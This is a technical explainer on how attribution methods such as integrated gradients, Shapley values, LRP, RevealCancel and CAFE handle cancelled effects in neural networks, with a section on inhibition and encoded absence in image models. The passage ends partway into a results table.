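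A larger weakness is that the count ignores magnitude. A unit that cancels an upward push of 0.001 counts as much as one that cancels 0.9, so the 49% figure does not mean that importance scores miss half of what matters. Some gradient-based scores can also detect some of the conflicts in the count. Integrated gradients, for example, can give a unit's inputs some importance if a bias keeps the unit active along part of the path from the reference.

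The 30% is harder to interpret because the FT-Transformers use GELU, whose output is rarely exactly zero, and Dejl and colleagues do not specify when they treat such a unit as inactive. Two downward pushes can also conflict in a GELU unit, so the argument for an upper bound no longer holds. The forest cover dataset, one of the seven used for multilayer perceptrons, has the same problem.

### Does a zero score mislead?

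At (1, 1), a score of zero correctly predicts the effect of removing chest pain alone, but not the effect of removing worsening pain alone. Someone who used gradient-based scores to find which recorded symptom was lowering the risk estimate would get the wrong answer.

Larger scores do not fix this. Suppose each score predicts the effect of removing that symptom, and their sum predicts the effect of removing both. Scores of (0, 0) are off by 0.9 for worsening pain. Scores of (0.9, −0.9) are correct for worsening pain but off by 0.9 for chest pain, and the Shapley values are off by 0.45 for each. All three pairs correctly predict the effect of removing both. No pair of scores can make every prediction correct, because the separate effects, 0 and −0.9, do not add up to the joint effect of 0.

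A score of zero is sometimes more useful, however. Shrikumar and colleagues note that activity below a unit's threshold may be only noise. In their DNA network, units in the early layers detect short patterns, and the input to a detector that does not fire may carry no information. They got less noisy scores by using the Rescale rule in those layers and treating upward and downward effects separately only in a later layer.

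The main objection to scores that reveal cancelled effects comes from implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations* explains that this requirement is meant to keep details such as a network's architecture from influencing the scores. DeepLIFT violates it, while integrated gradients satisfy it because they depend only on the gradients of the function.

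Suppose we add two identical hidden units to a network, with output weights of 1,000 and −1,000. Their effects cancel for every input, so the network's predictions stay the same. But a score that showed every cancelled effect inside the network could now assign very large positive and negative effects to the units' inputs.

But implementation invariance does not require the zeros in the first table. Shapley values satisfy it too, and they give both symptoms nonzero scores. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) sets out a theorem that explains how much freedom remains. It concerns methods that satisfy four requirements:

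- completeness
- zero scores for features that the function does not depend on
- implementation invariance
- linearity, under which the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores

Every such method averages gradients along one or more paths from the reference to the input. Integrated gradients use a straight line, the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike, but averaging over several paths can too. In the heart-attack unit, adding chest pain first gives scores of (0.9, −0.9), and adding worsening pain first gives (0, 0). The Shapley result is the average of these two paths. Integrated gradients therefore give zeros because they use the straight line.

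The objection has more force for conflicts inside a network. Both of these networks compute the smaller of two inputs:

i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂) and i₂ − ReLU(i₂ − i₁)

With i₁ = 5, i₂ = 3 and a reference of zero, i₂ counteracts i₁ in the left network's hidden unit, while i₁ counteracts i₂ in the right network's. Implementation invariance requires the same scores for both networks, so those scores cannot show which input is the suppressor inside the hidden unit.

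*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) acknowledges that scores can also depend on a model's implementation. Dejl and colleagues deliberately give up invariance so they can find conflicts even when these do not change the final output. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different questions. Someone who wants to know how a prediction depends on a patient's symptoms should get the same answer from both networks, but someone who plans to edit or remove a hidden unit needs to know what that unit does, which differs between the two networks.

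## Scores that keep upward and downward effects apart

Some scoring methods treat inputs that push a unit up separately from those that push it down, so cancelled effects can still get a score. The table shows the results of three of these methods on the heart-attack unit, ReLU(0.9·x₁ − x₂), for the patient with both symptoms, (1, 1), and the patient whose pain worsens only slightly, (1, 0.5). The reference is (0, 0), and chest pain's score is listed first.

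| Method | Scores at (1, 1) | Scores at (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| LRP with α = 2, β = 1 | 0, 0 | 0.8, −0.4 |
| RevealCancel | 0.45, −0.45 | 0.65, −0.25 |
| CAFE with c = 0 | 0, 0 | 0.9, −0.5 |
| CAFE with c = 0.5 | 0.45, −0.45 | 0.9, −0.5 |
| CAFE with c = 1 | 0.9, −0.9 | 0.9, −0.5 |

### Separate weights in relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues proposed in 2015, passes the network's output back layer by layer as "relevance". Each unit divides the relevance it receives among its inputs. Shrikumar and colleagues note that the original rules amount to gradient times input, apart from a scaling factor and adjustments for numerical stability.

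A later form of the rule weights the two sides separately. Let U be the sum of a unit's upward contributions and D the size of the sum of its downward ones. If the unit has relevance R, the rule gives

- α·(u/U)·R to a feature that pushes up by u
- −β·(d/D)·R to a feature that pushes down by d

The user chooses α and β so that α − β = 1, which makes the scores add up to R when the unit has inputs of both signs.

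At (1, 0.5) the unit outputs 0.4. With α = 2 and β = 1, chest pain gets 0.8 and worsening pain gets −0.4. With α = 1 and β = 0, they get 0.4 and 0, so the suppressor disappears from the explanation. At (1, 1) the unit outputs 0, so there is no relevance to divide and every choice of α and β gives zeros. The same happens deep inside a network, where an inactive ReLU unit receives no relevance because it adds nothing to later sums. The choice of α and β therefore affects how strongly a conflict appears in the scores only when the unit is active.

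### RevealCancel

Shrikumar and colleagues solved this problem by also considering what each side would have done without the other. Their RevealCancel rule for DeepLIFT computes two effects for a unit with activation function f and reference pre-activation z₀:

up = ½·[f(z₀ + U) − f(z₀)] + ½·[f(z₀ + U − D) − f(z₀ − D)]

down = ½·[f(z₀ − D) − f(z₀)] + ½·[f(z₀ + U − D) − f(z₀ + U)]

The first term of each formula adds one side to the reference on its own, and the second adds it after the other side. The results are the Shapley values of the two sides, with each side treated as a single feature. The rule then divides each side's value among its features in proportion to their contributions.

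For the patient with both symptoms, U = 0.9 and D = 1. The upward effect is ½·0.9 + ½·0 = 0.45, and the downward effect is ½·0 + ½·(−0.9) = −0.45. These equal the Shapley values because each side has only one feature. RevealCancel and Shapley values differ for the unit with two sufficient suppressors, ReLU(x₁ − 2·x₂ − 2·x₃) at (1, 1, 1). RevealCancel gives 0.5, −0.25 and −0.25, while the Shapley values are 1/3, −1/6 and −1/6. However many suppressors the unit has, RevealCancel gives x₁ half the effect it has alone, because it treats the suppressors as one group.

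The rule was designed for cases such as min(i₁, i₂), which the network computes as i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂). With inputs of 3 and 2 and a reference of zero, the hidden unit has U = 3, D = 2 and an output of 1.

1. The Rescale rule multiplies both contributions by the output change divided by the pre-activation change, which is 1/1. Inside the hidden unit, i₁ gets 3 and i₂ gets −2.
2. The network subtracts the hidden unit from i₁. The total for i₁ is 3 − 3 = 0, and the total for i₂ is 2.
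3. RevealCancel gives i₁ an effect of ½·3 + ½·1 = 2 inside the hidden unit, and i₂ an effect of ½·0 + ½·(1 − 3) = −1.
4. After the subtraction, i₁ gets 3 − 2 = 1 and i₂ gets 1.

Both pairs add up to the output of 2, but only the second gives any credit to i₁.

The scores must also carry a cancelled effect through the next layer. The heart-attack unit outputs 0 at both (1, 1) and the reference, so a later unit receives no difference from it. Shrikumar and colleagues keep the positive and negative parts of the difference separate, here 0.45 and −0.45. When the parts cancel exactly, their method splits each part's weight equally between the next unit's upward and downward sides.

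They tested the rule on simulated DNA sequences of 200 letters. A quarter of the sequences contained only the pattern for the protein GATA1, a quarter only the pattern for the protein TAL1, a quarter both, and a quarter neither. The network had to detect each pattern and also whether both were present. This last output, like a minimum, depends on both inputs, so a good score should credit both patterns.

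Gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a score of zero or less in sequences that contained both TAL1 and GATA1 motifs. RevealCancel and guided backpropagation times input never did, but the latter wrongly credited TAL1 on the task that concerned only GATA1.

Shrikumar and colleagues warn that RevealCancel can amplify noise, and in the DNA network they got cleaner scores by limiting it to the fully connected layer. On handwritten digits, they erased up to a fifth of the pixels in each of 1,000 images to turn one digit into another. RevealCancel chose the pixels better than the other methods that work backwards from the output. Here, however, replacing it with the Rescale rule in various layers made the results worse.

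### How CAFE carries two totals through a network

CAFE (Conflict-Aware Feature-wise Explanations) keeps an upward and a downward total for every unit. Both totals are zero or positive, and they stay separate up to the output. Dejl and colleagues compute them in a forward pass, starting with the input features. The size of the difference between a feature and its reference value goes into the feature's upward total if the feature is above the reference, and into its downward total if it is below.

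For a weighted sum, a positive weight keeps each total on its own side and a negative weight swaps the sides. A positive bias adds to the upward total and a negative bias to the downward total:

U = Σᵢ (upᵢ·wᵢ⁺ + downᵢ·wᵢ⁻) + b⁺

D = Σᵢ (upᵢ·wᵢ⁻ + downᵢ·wᵢ⁺) + b⁻

Here w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and w⁻ is the absolute value of the weight if it is negative and 0 otherwise. The bias is split in the same way. U − D equals the unit's pre-activation minus its reference value, which comes from a copy of the network without biases.

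At the activation function, CAFE calculates in two ways how much of each total to pass on. Dejl and colleagues call the results peak and linear score flows. Peak flows include effects that opposing inputs cancelled, while linear flows cover only the change from the reference output to the actual one.

For a ReLU unit with a reference pre-activation of zero, the peak flows are simply U upward and the smaller of U and D downward. The downward side cannot remove more than the upward side supplied. The linear flows are U and D if the unit is active, and zero if it isn't. A constant c between 0 and 1, the conflict sensitivity constant, then mixes the two:

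flow = (1 − c)·linear flow + c·peak flow

In the heart-attack unit at (1, 1), the peak flows are 0.9 in each direction and the linear flows are 0. Setting c to 1 therefore gives scores of 0.9 and −0.9, setting it to 0.5 halves them, and setting it to 0 makes both zero. At (1, 0.5), the unit is active and the peak and linear flows are equal, so c makes no difference.

Gradient-based scores jump when a ReLU unit switches on, and the constant c also controls the size of this jump. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with x₁ = 1 and c = 1, moving x₂ from −1.01 to −0.99 changes the scores from (1, −1) to (1, −0.99). With c = 0.5, the same move changes them from (0.5, −0.5) to (1, −0.99).

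### Flows through a GELU unit

GELU needs four flows because an upward change in its input can lower its output, and a downward change can raise it. The table uses the GELU unit from Dejl and colleagues, with a reference pre-activation of 0, U = 0.5 and D = 1.5.

| Flow | Peak | Linear | Mixed with c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward push raising the output | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Upward push lowering the output | 0.06 | 0 | 0.03 |
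| Downward push raising the output | 0.06 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Downward push lowering the output | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

The upward push alone would raise the output from 0 to 0.35, which explains the first peak flow. The last peak flow adds the observed fall of 0.16 to the 0.35 that the downward push cancelled. The 0.06 is the difference between the output for the downward push alone, −0.10, and the actual output, −0.16. CAFE adds it to both directions so that the total doesn't change. In every column, subtracting the lowering flows from the raising flows gives the actual change of −0.16, apart from rounding.

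CAFE also caps each linear flow at the corresponding peak flow, which prevents scores far beyond anything the unit could output. Dejl and colleagues illustrate the problem with a GELU unit whose published scores match weights of 50 and −51. When both inputs move from 1 to 2, the output rises from −0.16 to −0.05, and the Rescale rule gives the inputs scores of −5.66 and 5.77. But lowering the unit's summed input can raise this output by at most 0.16, because GELU approaches zero for very negative values. With c = 0, CAFE gives the inputs scores of −0.05 and 0.16.

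### From the output back to the features

CAFE's backward pass splits the output's two totals among the input features. It first divides each flow by the total it came from, which gives a multiplier for each route through an activation function. With these multipliers held constant, the network becomes a chain of weighted sums, so an ordinary gradient calculation can trace how much of each output total came from each feature.

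Every feature gets an upward and a downward score, and subtracting the second from the first gives a combined score. The biases get their own pair of scores, which can matter for individual predictions. In the intensive-care data, the network wrongly classed a 77-year-old patient as likely to survive. CAFE attributed this mainly to the network's negative bias, which outweighed the patient's age. The Rescale rule did not show the bias's effect.

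The conflict score summarises how much the features oppose each other:

conflict score = min(sum of upward feature scores, sum of downward feature scores)

In the heart-attack unit at (1, 1), it is 0.9 with c = 1, the same as the magnitude of the conflict.

Separate scores also show when one feature has both upward and downward effects. For the intensive-care patient whose low blood oxygen scored zero under most gradient-based methods, CAFE with c = 1 gives low oxygen an upward score of 0.42 and the planned admission a downward score of 0.75. Age gets 0.54 upward because it raises the predicted risk through one hidden unit, and 0.27 downward because it also helps keep the unit that responds to low oxygen inactive. With c = 0, low oxygen gets zero and age gets only the upward 0.54.

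### Conflicts that a combined score cannot show

In the XNOR network, 1 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁), each input pushes one hidden unit up and the other down. At (1, 1), RevealCancel gives x₁ an effect of 0.5 in the first hidden unit and −0.5 in the second. Both units have the same output weight, so the total is zero for x₁, and likewise for x₂. CAFE with c = 1 gives each input an upward score of 1 and a downward score of 1, and gives the output bias an upward score of 1. Each input's two scores also combine to zero, so the conflict is visible only if the user keeps them separate.

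The minimum shows another limitation. The next table gives combined scores for i₁ = 3 and i₂ = 2 in two networks that compute the same function.

| Network | RevealCancel | CAFE, c = 0 | CAFE, c = 0.5 | CAFE, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂) | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| i₂ − ReLU(i₂ − i₁) | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |

In the first network, the hidden unit is active, so c has no effect and the combined scores repeat the result that RevealCancel was meant to correct. The separate scores are more informative, since i₁ gets 3 upward and 3 downward. In the second network, the hidden unit is inactive, and raising c from 0 to 1 moves all the credit from one input to the other. RevealCancel gives the same scores for both networks here, though not in general.

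The first network's conflict score is also 3, even though its inputs do not conflict in their effect on the output. The conflict score therefore measures cancellation along the network's internal routes, not whether one group of inputs counteracts another.

*How do features act in an individual prediction* (2026), a study of tree-based models, found a related limit to single scores. It sorts features by how they act. For example, a feature is redundant if another can substitute for it, and gated if its effect depends on another feature. The study tested whether SHAP values could distinguish these two types. Using a feature's own SHAP value gave an accuracy of 0.59, and using its main and interaction parts gave 0.66, both little better than chance. Adding the total score of all the other features raised the accuracy to 0.96.

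Effects can also cancel within one feature's score. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes signed maps in which a pixel's effects at different evaluation points cancel, even though the model responds to that pixel. This cancellation also usefully removes importance from backgrounds, whose influence varies in direction more than the object's. Because it occurs between evaluation points, it doesn't show whether two inputs to a unit oppose each other.

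### What CAFE guarantees

Dejl and colleagues prove that, for fully connected ReLU networks with c = 1 and a reference of zero, CAFE has local conflict awareness and so never underreports a minimal conflict at a single unit. This is because a feature that pushes a unit up keeps its whole contribution as its score. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its pre-activation, so no conflict involving that feature can have a larger magnitude than that score. The suppressors share a negative score. In an active unit, features on both sides keep their whole contributions.

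The guarantee allows scores that are too large. For the unit with an upward contribution of 4 and downward contributions of 3, 2 and 1, CAFE gives the upward feature a score of 4 and divides −4 among the others as −2, −1.33 and −0.67. But each of the unit's two minimal conflicts has a magnitude of only 1. Because CAFE treats the three downward features as one group, its scores also don't show that the feature contributing −3 counteracts the upward one by itself, while the other two do so only as a pair.

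For any c, CAFE also gives a score of zero to features at their reference values, and its combined scores satisfy linearity. Completeness holds if the bias scores are included and the starting point is the output of the copy without biases.

### Tests with known answers

In the synthetic networks built to contain cancellations, CAFE with c = 1 had an error of 0.00 for every number of features. This confirms that the method works as intended, but it is weak evidence that the scores are right in general, because the c = 1 setting is designed to produce exactly the scores defined as correct in these tests.

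Networks trained on data with the same kind of cancellation are a harder test, because training can spread a cancellation over many units. The table shows the root-mean-square error.

| Score | 2 features, ReLU | 5 features, ReLU | 2 features, GELU | 4 features, GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 3.18 | 2.06 | 3.07 | 2.28 |
| Shapley values from sampled orders | 1.59 | 1.12 | 1.59 | 1.29 |
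| CAFE, c = 0.5 | 1.85 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 1.24 |
| CAFE, c = 1 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 1.01 |

CAFE with c = 1 had the lowest error in each case, but its lead was much smaller with GELU and four features. Dejl and colleagues left RevealCancel, CAFE's closest predecessor, out of all their experiments because the only available software did not work with theirs. They also appear not to have tested LRP with separate weights, since the LRP scores had the same errors as gradient times input on the ReLU networks.

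### Predicting changes in real models

Real data have no known correct scores, so Dejl and colleagues mainly measured infidelity, the error in predicting how a model's output changes when its inputs change. They added random noise to continuous features, sometimes redrew categorical ones, and used the scores to predict each new output as if every feature had a fixed, additive effect. The table shows results for multilayer perceptrons on four of the seven tabular datasets they tested, using the larger of two sizes of input change. Lower values are better, and they are comparable only within a column.

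| Score | HELOC (home loans) | MIMIC-IV (intensive care) | Covertype (forest cover) | Adult (income) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 36.30 | 4.88 | 1,681.93 | 51.93 |
| Shapley values from sampled orders | 31.80 | 4.82 | 1,589.68 | 51.96 |
| CAFE, c = 0 | 38.45 | 5.04 | 1,682.70 | 51.85 |
| CAFE, c = 0.5 | 30.23 | 4.50 | 1,661.20 | 51.84 |
| CAFE, c = 1 | 29.84 | 4.97 | 1,687.21 | 51.84 |

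CAFE's clearest gain was on HELOC, where its error with c = 0.5 was about 17% lower than that of integrated gradients. On Adult, the difference was about 0.2%, which matters little in practice. Sampled Shapley values were best on Covertype but took nearly 11 times as long as CAFE.

HELOC's network also had the largest share of inactive units with nonzero inputs, 80%, so it may have had more cancelled effects to recover. But the intensive-care networks had the smallest share, 31%, and c = 0.5 still reduced their error by about 8%. The share of inactive units alone does not predict how much CAFE will help.

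Across the datasets, c = 0.5 usually did better than c = 1. Dejl and colleagues suggest that real conflicts are more complex than synthetic ones, so scores that include them fully are noisier. The heart-attack unit shows that c = 0.5 can do better even without noise. At (1, 1), the scores from either c = 0 or c = 1 are off by 0.9 for one of the two single removals, for a total squared error of 0.81. The scores from c = 0.5 are off by 0.45 for both removals, for a total of 0.405.

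A measure that tests many changes at once can therefore score a compromise higher than a full account of the conflict. However, with the larger changes, c = 1 was slightly better than c = 0.5 on HELOC and on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending.

On FT-Transformers, CAFE with c = 0.5 beat the other fast methods on five of the seven datasets, but little of this advantage came from counting cancelled effects. On German Credit with the larger changes, integrated gradients had an error of 1.45, compared with 1.31 for CAFE with c = 0, which ignores cancelled effects, and 1.30 for CAFE with c = 0.5. On the intensive-care data, c = 0.5 did worse than c = 0, with an error of 8.86 against 8.65.

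Dejl and colleagues apply CAFE to these transformers by treating the attention pattern, which determines how much each position takes from every other, as a set of fixed weights. The scores therefore leave out any conflicting effects that inputs have on the attention pattern itself.

They also measured how much the scores change when the input changes slightly. For the HELOC perceptrons, this measure was 0.194 for gradient times input, 0.110 for the Rescale rule and 0.059 for CAFE with c = 1. This fits the earlier ReLU example, in which only c = 1 kept CAFE's scores from jumping as the unit switched on.

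### Conflict scores when the data change

If a model learns from two features that always agree, the features should start to conflict when they stop agreeing. Dejl and colleagues tested this with two categorical features that always had the same value in training, which was also the correct answer. The conflict scores rose when they made the second feature always differ from the first, and fell when they instead set it to zero to represent missing data.

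The fall may be partly due to how CAFE assigns scores. It gives no score to a feature at its reference value, so if the reference was also zero, as in the other synthetic tests, the missing feature could not be part of a conflict.

A second experiment used images with one handwritten digit above another. In training, both digits indicated the class. In one test set, the researchers replaced the lower digit with a random one, so it no longer indicated the class. In another, they replaced it with a picture of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, which was absent from the training data. They compared the conflict scores of internal features with the maximum logit, the highest class score before conversion to probabilities. A low maximum logit is a common sign of unfamiliar input.

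The maximum logit fell by a similar amount in both cases, although Dejl and colleagues had expected a smaller fall for the random digits. The conflict scores tended to rise only for the random digits. These results fit Dietterich and Guyer's hypothesis that maximum-logit detectors respond to the absence of familiar features, not to conflict from new ones. A conflict score could help distinguish contradictory evidence from missing evidence, which the maximum logit alone did not do here. Dejl and colleagues describe the study as largely exploratory, and it used only small networks and artificial changes.

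### Where CAFE fails

CAFE can give a nonzero score to a feature that has no effect. The function ReLU(−ReLU(1 − x)) is always zero, because the inner ReLU is never negative and so the outer one never receives a positive value. At x = 1, CAFE with c = 1 still gives x a score of +1 and the bias a score of −1. Inside the inner unit, x cancels the bias, so CAFE passes on an effect of size 1 in each direction. At the outer unit, CAFE treats these effects as an ordinary conflict, because its rule doesn't account for which values the inner unit can produce.

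CAFE can also miss an effect. In the GELU unit with inputs of −2 and −5, the second input cancels the first one's effect on the output. Because both inputs are negative, CAFE groups them and compares only the end points, which gives both a score of about zero. Checking the minimum of the GELU curve between those points could recover the effect, but Dejl and colleagues doubt that this would make the scores much more informative, and it would make the method considerably more complicated.

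Choosing c takes judgement. Dejl and colleagues recommend 0.5 as a default, but note that c can vary by layer, with low values in early layers that carry noisy detail and higher values in later ones. This resembles the mixture of Rescale and RevealCancel in the DNA network. Dejl and colleagues did no user studies, so it is unknown whether two scores per feature, plus a pair for the biases, help people understand a model better than a single score does.

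## Inhibition and encoded absence in image models

Most of the tests so far used tabular data, where every input has a name and a doctor or lender can judge whether one input should count against another. A channel in an image network may take its inputs from hundreds of earlier channels, which have no such labels. Hamblin and colleagues found that slightly more than half of all weights in networks trained on ImageNet are negative. The purpose of any one negative weight is often unclear.

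Wang and colleagues give a general reason for having negative weights. Without them, a network cannot mark off a closed region of its input space. A unit that responds only to mid-grey pixels, for example, has to switch on as brightness rises and switch off as it rises further. XOR requires the same rise and fall, so a network without negative weights cannot compute it. This explains why negative weights help a unit to be selective, but not what a particular negative weight does in a trained network.

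### Curves that inhibit curve detectors

The first answers came from reading weights by hand. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined units in InceptionV1 that respond to curves of a particular orientation. These units take much of their input from simpler curve detectors in earlier layers, with a 5-by-5 grid of weights for each pair of channels. The weights along the shape of the curve are positive when the earlier detector prefers a similar orientation and negative when it prefers the opposite one.

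*Curve Detectors*, a 2020 article from the same project, reports that on real images one of these units, mixed3b:379, is active in only 11% of cases and has an average pre-activation of about −200. Straight lines and images without arcs tend to leave the pre-activation near zero. The lowest values come from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation, as expected from the unit's weights.

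In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a small network by hand, following the method they had found in InceptionV1. Its curve units responded to drawn curves of many sizes and orientations much as the trained units did. This is good evidence for their account of the whole circuit, but it does not isolate the effect of the negative weights.

Inhibition also appears between more complex features. Olah and colleagues found two mirrored pathways in InceptionV1, one for dog heads facing left and one for dog heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other over several layers, and later units respond to heads facing either way.

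### Images that excite and inhibit a unit at once

Researchers usually find out what a unit responds to by collecting the images that activate it most. Hamblin and colleagues doubt that collecting the images with the lowest pre-activations is enough to study inhibition, partly because a ReLU discards negative values and partly because people often can't make sense of such images.

They tested the second point with 48 people and 15 features from each of three layers of InceptionV1. The features were directions found by clustering activations, not single channels. For each feature, participants saw six images that strongly excited it, then looked at nine more and picked another that excited it and the one that inhibited it most. Participants picked exciting images well in all three layers, but they were significantly better at picking the inhibiting image in the first layer than in the middle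 and late ones (p ≈ 0.00001). In the first layer, the inhibiting image is roughly the exciting one with its colours reversed, whereas a dog's snout or a car wheel has no obvious opposite.

Hamblin and colleagues therefore look at maximally tense images, which strongly excite and strongly inhibit a unit at the same time. On these images the negative weights make a difference to the output, because without them the unit would switch on. To find such images, they give each feature hᵢ in an earlier layer the score

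sᵢ = hᵢ · ∂z/∂hᵢ

where z is the unit's pre-activation. They then add up the two sides separately:

- E⁺ is the sum of the positive scores.
- E⁻ is the sum of the negative scores, with their signs dropped.

This is gradient times input, computed for the pre-activation because it would give only zeros for the output of an inactive ReLU unit. The heart-attack unit shows the four possible cases.

| Patient (chest pain, worsening pain) | E⁺ | E⁻ | Pre-activation | Equivalent image |
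|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | exciting |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | inhibiting |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | neither |
| (1, 1) | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 | tense |

A search for the lowest pre-activation would return (0, 1), a patient for whom the negative weight does not change the output. Hamblin and colleagues use a selection rule that returns (1, 1) instead. They take only images whose pre-activation is slightly below zero, apparently by no more than half a standard deviation, and keep the ten with the largest E⁺ + E⁻. Because E⁺ and E⁻ are nearly equal in these images, a large sum means that both are large.

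The rule depends on E⁺ − E⁻ being close to the real pre-activation. Between neighbouring layers, the two differ only by the bias. Across more layers, E⁺ − E⁻ only approximates the pre-activation, so Hamblin and colleagues compared them for 20 class scores on all the ImageNet validation images. The correlation was almost perfect for most hidden layers but much weaker for scores traced back to the pixels. It was also lower in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales activations and is common in image models.

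In some of the tense images for the curve detector mixed3b:379, an exciting curve and an inhibiting curve lay in different parts of the picture, and a heat map of the scores was enough to explain the result. In the rest, both effects came from the same spot through different channels, so the heat map highlighted the same place for both.

For images of the second kind, Hamblin and colleagues generate two new pictures. One exaggerates the earlier features that excited the unit, and the other exaggerates those that inhibited it. In a test on 20 units in each of five layers, the first picture raised the units' activations and the second lowered them, as intended.

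They also mapped a single unit, mixed3b:9, grouping 10,000 images by the pattern of their scores. An image generated to minimize the unit's activation suggests that low-frequency patterns, such as smooth areas, inhibit it. Some images on the map contain both these patterns and ones that excite the unit, and the inhibition keeps its response to them moderate. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, propose that this is the general role of inhibition. On their account, each feature has a surround of similar patterns that would wrongly activate it without the inhibitory weights.

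### Interference that looks like inhibition

E⁺ and E⁻ can also both be large for an image unrelated to what the unit detects. This happens because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than a layer has dimensions. Olah and colleagues found an example in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. A later unit that uses the dog feature must then cancel the input that a car adds.

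Three features and two hidden units are enough to show the problem. Suppose a, b and c are each 0 or 1 and rarely occur together, and the hidden units are

h₁ = a + c and h₂ = b + c

Later units can recover a as ReLU(h₁ − h₂), b as ReLU(h₂ − h₁) and c as ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1). The table shows the unit for a.

| Active features | h₁ | h₂ | Pushes on the unit for a | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | +1, 0 | 1 |
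| b | 0 | 1 | 0, −1 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 1 | +1, −1 | 0 |
| a and b | 1 | 1 | +1, −1 | 0 (should be 1) |

When only c is active, the unit for a is tense, although c is irrelevant to it. Hidden units h₁ and h₂ do counteract each other, and removing h₂ would switch the unit on, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network treats c as evidence against a. The last two rows have identical hidden activations, so no score computed from this layer alone can separate them.

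Hamblin and colleagues produced the effect in trained networks. Their first toy model computes the absolute value of each of six independent inputs. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), an exact solution needs two hidden units per input, or 12 in all. They trained versions with 12, 10, 8 and 6 hidden units on data in which each input was zero 99% of the time, then switched on one input at a time.

With 12 hidden units, each input excited its own output and had no effect on the others. With fewer hidden units, each input also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs. The networks still worked on these inputs because excitation exceeded inhibition only for the correct output. Their errors grew as more inputs were active together, as in the last row of the table.

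A second model computed XOR for six pairs of inputs. Even the version with 12 hidden units had a tense output when both inputs of a pair were on, because the network uses that tension to reach the right answer. The smaller versions added the same irrelevant excitation and inhibition as before.

Dejl and colleagues' definition of counteraction separates the two cases when applied to the inputs of the whole network. In the absolute-value model, only one input is nonzero, so no two inputs can conflict, and the conflict exists only among the hidden units. In the XOR model, the two active inputs conflict. But applying the definition this way requires knowing the true input features, and nobody knows them for a network trained on photographs.

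Hamblin and colleagues looked for indirect signs of superposition in InceptionV1. If superposition causes much of the tension, the same images should be tense for many unrelated units. They took 20 random units per layer, selected a set of images for each unit, and divided the number of different images by the total number selected, so a ratio of 1 means that no two units share an image. The ratio stayed near 1 in every layer for the images that activated each unit most, but fell substantially in the deeper layers for the images with the largest E⁺ + E⁻.

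Some images were among the top 100 for at least 15 of the 20 units. Most showed one obvious thing, such as a dog's face, a bird or an emergency vehicle, which fits superposition better than the images containing many features at once. Strong overall activation in the earlier layer could also explain the overlap. Each score is an activation times a gradient, so an image that activates that layer strongly will get a large total for almost every unit, with or without superposition. The result is a good reason to distrust tense images in deep layers, but it does not show how much of the inhibition in those layers is interference.

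### Units that respond to something missing

Inhibition can also make the absence of a pattern informative. *What is Missing?* calls this an encoded absence. A unit encodes the absence of a concept, in the context of an input x, if adding the concept lowers its activation:

f(x with the concept) < f(x without the concept)

A concept here is any family of input patterns with a common effect on the unit, such as pictures of dog snouts.

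The heart-attack unit encodes the absence of worsening pain for a patient with chest pain, since adding the symptom lowers the output from 0.9 to 0. For a patient without chest pain, the output is 0 either way. A ReLU unit can encode an absence only if something else raises its output above zero, and *What is Missing?* lists another concept, an average over the previous layer, and the bias as possible sources.

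This brings the definition close to counteraction. If a ReLU unit's output is zero at the reference, any concept that lowers its output also counteracts the remaining features taken together, because they keep the output above zero when the concept is absent. This does not follow for a pre-activation, since worsening pain lowers it from 0 to −1 even when there is no chest pain to counteract.

With a reference of zero, ordinary importance scores give no credit to a missing symptom or pattern. A different reference can change that, but *What is Missing?* keeps the reference and changes the input instead, in two ways:

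- Non-target attribution computes the scores for one class on images of other classes, where the missing concept is likely to be present. A negative score then marks a possible encoded absence.
- Feature visualisation through minimisation searches for the input that gives a unit its lowest pre-activation.

The Hassenstein–Reichardt detector, a model of motion detection in flies, shows how inhibition and encoded absence work. It subtracts leftward motion from rightward motion, so it responds when the whole scene moves right but not when a predator looms. An approaching object spreads out in both directions, and the two signals cancel.

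The researchers built a small network with this detector as its first output and the average of the two directions as its second. If each direction of motion gives a signal of 1, the outputs are 1 and 0.5 for rightward motion alone, and 0 and 1 for motion in both directions. On a rightward sequence, integrated gradients marked only the rightward motion as important for the first output. On the two-way sequence, leftward motion got a negative score for the same output. The patch with the lowest activation also showed leftward motion.

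One network was trained to detect whether an image contained a green pixel among 8 to 12 red, blue or mixed ones. The other pixels raised its "no green" output and green lowered it, as one might design it by hand. Less expectedly, the "green" output also encoded the absence of red pixels, even though red pixels were equally common in both classes and their absence therefore carried no information about the task.

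### Pasting in the missing pattern

*What is Missing?* tested whether large image classifiers encode absences. For every channel in the last layer before the classifier, the researchers collected the 100 images that activated it most, pasted a 48×48-pixel patch into a random corner of each image, and measured the channel's activation again. The patches came from the image regions with the lowest or highest activation for that channel, or were random. The table shows the average over all channels in two convolutional networks, VGG19 and ResNet-50, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16.

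| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
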